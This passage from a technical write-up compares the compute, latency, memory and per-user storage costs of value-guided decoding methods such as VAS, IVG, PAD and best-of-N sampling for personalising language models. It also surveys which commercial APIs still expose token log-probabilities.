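An unguided model runs once for each token it writes. Value-guided decoding also runs one or more guide models, generates extra drafts, or does both. Han and colleagues estimate that VAS needs one run of the base model plus $k$ value estimates per token. If the base model uses computation $m$ per token and the value function or reward model uses $n$, each token of the final response takes computation $m + kn$ with VAS and $N(m + n)$ with best-of-N sampling.

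"Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization" estimates that best-of-128 takes at least six times as much computation as value augmented sampling (VAS). With 20 candidates and a value function as large as the base model, VAS takes as much computation per token as 21 runs of the base model. Even with a reward model that adds almost no computation, best-of-128 takes at least 128 runs per token, about 6.1 times as many.

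### The work behind a 300-token response

The table below shows how many tokens each method processes to produce a 300-token response, excluding the prompt and assuming that every model caches its calculations for earlier text. Chunk-level search uses the settings from the IVG experiments with chat models: two drafts, two continuations of each, and chunks of 30 tokens. It therefore takes ten rounds and generates 120 tokens in each. The last two columns give the total computation relative to unguided decoding, first for guides as large as the base model and then for guides a tenth of its size.

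| Method | Tokens through the base model | Tokens through the guides | Equal-sized guides | Guides a tenth of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 300 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Implicit token-wise guidance | 300 | 600 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Explicit token-wise guidance, 20 candidates | 300 | 6,000 | 21 | 3 |
| Explicit chunk-level search | 1,200 | 1,200 | 8 | 4.4 |
| IVG | 1,200 | 3,600 | 16 | 5.2 |
| Best-of-4 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 8 | 4.4 |
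| Best-of-128 | 38,400 | 38,400 | 256 | 141 |

The size of the guide can change which method needs less computation. Explicit token-wise guidance needs more than twice as much computation as chunk-level search when the guide is the same size as the base model, but about a third less when the guide is a tenth of that size. Smaller guides are usually less accurate, though. When Han and colleagues guided Llama 2 7B with a value function of 1 billion parameters, it did worse than a larger one but won 68% of dialogue comparisons with the unguided model. By their formula, the smaller guide reduced total computation from 21 times that of the unguided model to about 4 times.

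A value function that scores the whole vocabulary in one run would save even more computation, reducing the 6,000 guide tokens in the table to 300. Han and colleagues' best design of this kind learned the value of the prefix separately from the advantage of each token, but it still performed worse than scoring candidates one at a time. However, CLIPer and MAGE later used guides that score the whole vocabulary at once.

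Preference prompting takes much less compute than any of these methods. With a 50-token description of what the person likes, the base model has 50 more tokens to process, and it can process them in parallel before it starts generating the response.

### Delay and memory

Generating four drafts in parallel may take little longer than generating one, even though it requires more computation. When a graphics processor (GPU) generates a single response, it spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and one fetch can serve several drafts.

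This probably explains a result from Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who timed the components of IVG on one sample with Llama 2 70B and guides about a tenth of its size. Implicit token-wise guidance took much longer than explicit chunk-level search, even though, by the count above, it needs only about a quarter as much computation. They attribute the difference to how often the guides run, since implicit guidance runs two models at every token and chunk-level search runs one model every 30 tokens. Chunk-level search added little to the base model's time, and they suggest that using it alone may be more efficient in practice.

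A busy server could well reverse that ranking. Other people's requests would fill the GPU's spare capacity, so writing four drafts would take nearly four times as much GPU time as writing one.

Chen and colleagues measured PAD on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, with an 8B base model:

| Decoding | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 120 s | 17.0 GB |
| PAD, taking the top-scoring token | 256 s | 34.0 GB |
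| PAD, sampling among the top candidates | 358 s | 34.0 GB |
| Best of 10 responses | 1,250 s | 34.0 GB |

PAD took two to three times as long as the base model. Best-of-10 took ten times as long, which suggests that the system generated the ten responses one after another. Generating them in parallel would have been faster, so PAD's speed advantage is probably smaller than the table shows.

The extra 17 GB is about the size of one 8B model stored at two bytes per weight. PAD compares a tuned model with its reference, but the two differ only by a small adapter, so one copy of the weights can serve as both. The same guide would add proportionally less memory to a larger base model. A 70B model takes up about 140 GB, so the guide would add roughly 12%.

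Methods also differ in how soon they can show the first words. Token-wise guidance can display each token as soon as it is chosen. Chunk-level search with two drafts has to hold back any text on which the drafts still disagree, and best-of-N sampling can't show anything until every response is complete. At 50 tokens per second, a reader waiting for a 300-token response from best-of-N sampling would see nothing for six seconds.

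Explicit token-wise guidance adds a delay because the value function can't start until the base model has produced its shortlist. Generating 300 tokens therefore takes 600 runs in sequence, two per token. Implicit guides don't need the shortlist, so they can run at the same time as the base model if there is enough hardware.

### Storage for each person

Methods with shared value functions store very little per person. Six preference weights of the kind PReF learns fit into 24 bytes. PAD's weight vector has 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kB at two bytes each, and the system can recompute it from the person's stated preference when needed.

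A personal adapter is thousands of times larger than a PAD preference vector. The adapter that Chen and colleagues trained for PAD, which all users share, works out at about 21 million parameters, or 42 MB. If a method such as CoPe kept an adapter of that size for each of a million people, it would need 42 TB, compared with 8 GB for a million PAD vectors. That much disk space is affordable, but the server also has to load the right adapter into GPU memory before it can answer. With preference weights, it only has to multiply the shared scores by different numbers.

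### Which models reveal their probabilities

Token-wise guidance needs the base model's probabilities for several candidates at each step, but not its weights. Han and colleagues showed this in their 2024 home-search test with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered only through an application programming interface (API). They trained the value function on GPT-3.5's responses to 8,000 queries. At every step, they requested the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, added the value estimates and took the token with the highest total. This access was enough for the rise from 62.8% to 84.5% with a worked example in the prompt.

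The approach can never choose a token outside the top five, and a 300-token response would take 300 successive requests. The experiment also relied on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which developers can probably no longer use, since OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 23 October 2026 as its shutdown date.

OpenAI's newest models don't allow the same method. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, lists log-probabilities among the unsupported parameters for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The general reference page, *Create chat completion*, still defines the setting but says support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

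Some older models do return log-probabilities, but a decoder needs at least two candidate tokens per position to have a choice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers reported that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all returned the log-probability of the token they had chosen. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five candidates per position. Requests for two or more caused server errors on GPT-5.2 and, at first, on GPT-5.4, although a later request to GPT-5.4 for 20 succeeded. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027.

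Google has also reduced access to token probabilities. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced that developers using Gemini through Vertex AI could see the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. Less than a year and a half later, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug. Someone, apparently a Google employee, replied that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. J_Kvt still received log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, wrote that they had stopped working on 2.5 as well.

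Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Llama, Mistral or Gemma on their own hardware can read the logit of every token in the vocabulary and change it before sampling. The experiments with PAD and IVG relied on such models.

### What remains possible through an API

OpenAI's reference page also defines a "logit_bias" setting, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. Token-wise guidance uses the same arithmetic, but "logit_bias" keeps the number constant for the whole response. A developer could use it to discourage exclamation marks for someone who dislikes them. Unlike a value function, it couldn't favour "not" after one prefix and discourage it after another.

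Best-of-N sampling needs only finished text. According to the same page, a request can return up to 128 responses if the model supports the setting, and OpenAI charges for the tokens in all of them. It would therefore bill 38,400 tokens for best-of-128 sampling with 300-token responses. Zhang and He raised the temperature in their experiments to make the drafts more varied, but developers can't do this with GPT-6.2 because it doesn't support changes to temperature.

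Chunk-level search, which also works without token probabilities, requires a model that will continue a partial response from exactly where the text ends. OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the model used with weak-to-strong search, to shut down in September 2026.

Tuning is becoming less available as an alternative. OpenAI has closed its self-serve tuning service to new customers, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. For developers who build on OpenAI's newest models, prompting is the simplest remaining way to personalise responses.

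### Personalisation in deployed assistants

These restrictions don't apply to a company that runs its own model, because it can read and change every logit. The limits of a major assistant's API therefore don't show whether the assistant uses value-guided decoding.

In its developer guide for GPT-6.2, OpenAI advises setting the tone through the prompt, from professional colleague to more conversational assistant. The sample instructions include one to consider who will read a message and what background they lack. This is ordinary preference prompting, and an assistant that stores a person's custom instructions or memories of earlier conversations can also add them to the prompt as text.

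The guide does not mention value functions or guided decoding. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI's own products do not use them, because a guide to the settings that outside developers can change would not need to explain how ChatGPT chooses its tokens internally.

Prompting also has a practical advantage when a company stores instructions for many people. OpenAI recommends placing stable instructions at the beginning of the input so that its servers can cache them and reuse the earlier calculations when the same opening is repeated. A personal profile placed there would add little computation after the first message of a conversation, whereas guidance has to run its extra models for every new token.

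Both approaches need maintenance when the base model changes. GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default than its predecessors, so OpenAI advises developers to review instructions such as "be concise". If left unchanged, a user's stored request for short answers might make them too short. A guidance strength chosen for the old model could likewise be too high for the new one, and a plain value function may need retraining because it estimates what the old model would write next. However, Chen and colleagues reused one guide across several base models without retraining it, so the amount of maintenance depends on the method. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model.

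Guidance could add proportionally less computation when a model reasons at length before it answers. If a model writes 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a 300-token response, implicit guidance of the response alone, with two guides as large as the base model, would add 600 tokens of work to 3,300. That is an increase of 18%, compared with 200% for the same response without reasoning. This assumes that the guides process only the prompt and the response. They would then score each token without access to the base model's reasoning, which could make their estimates less accurate.
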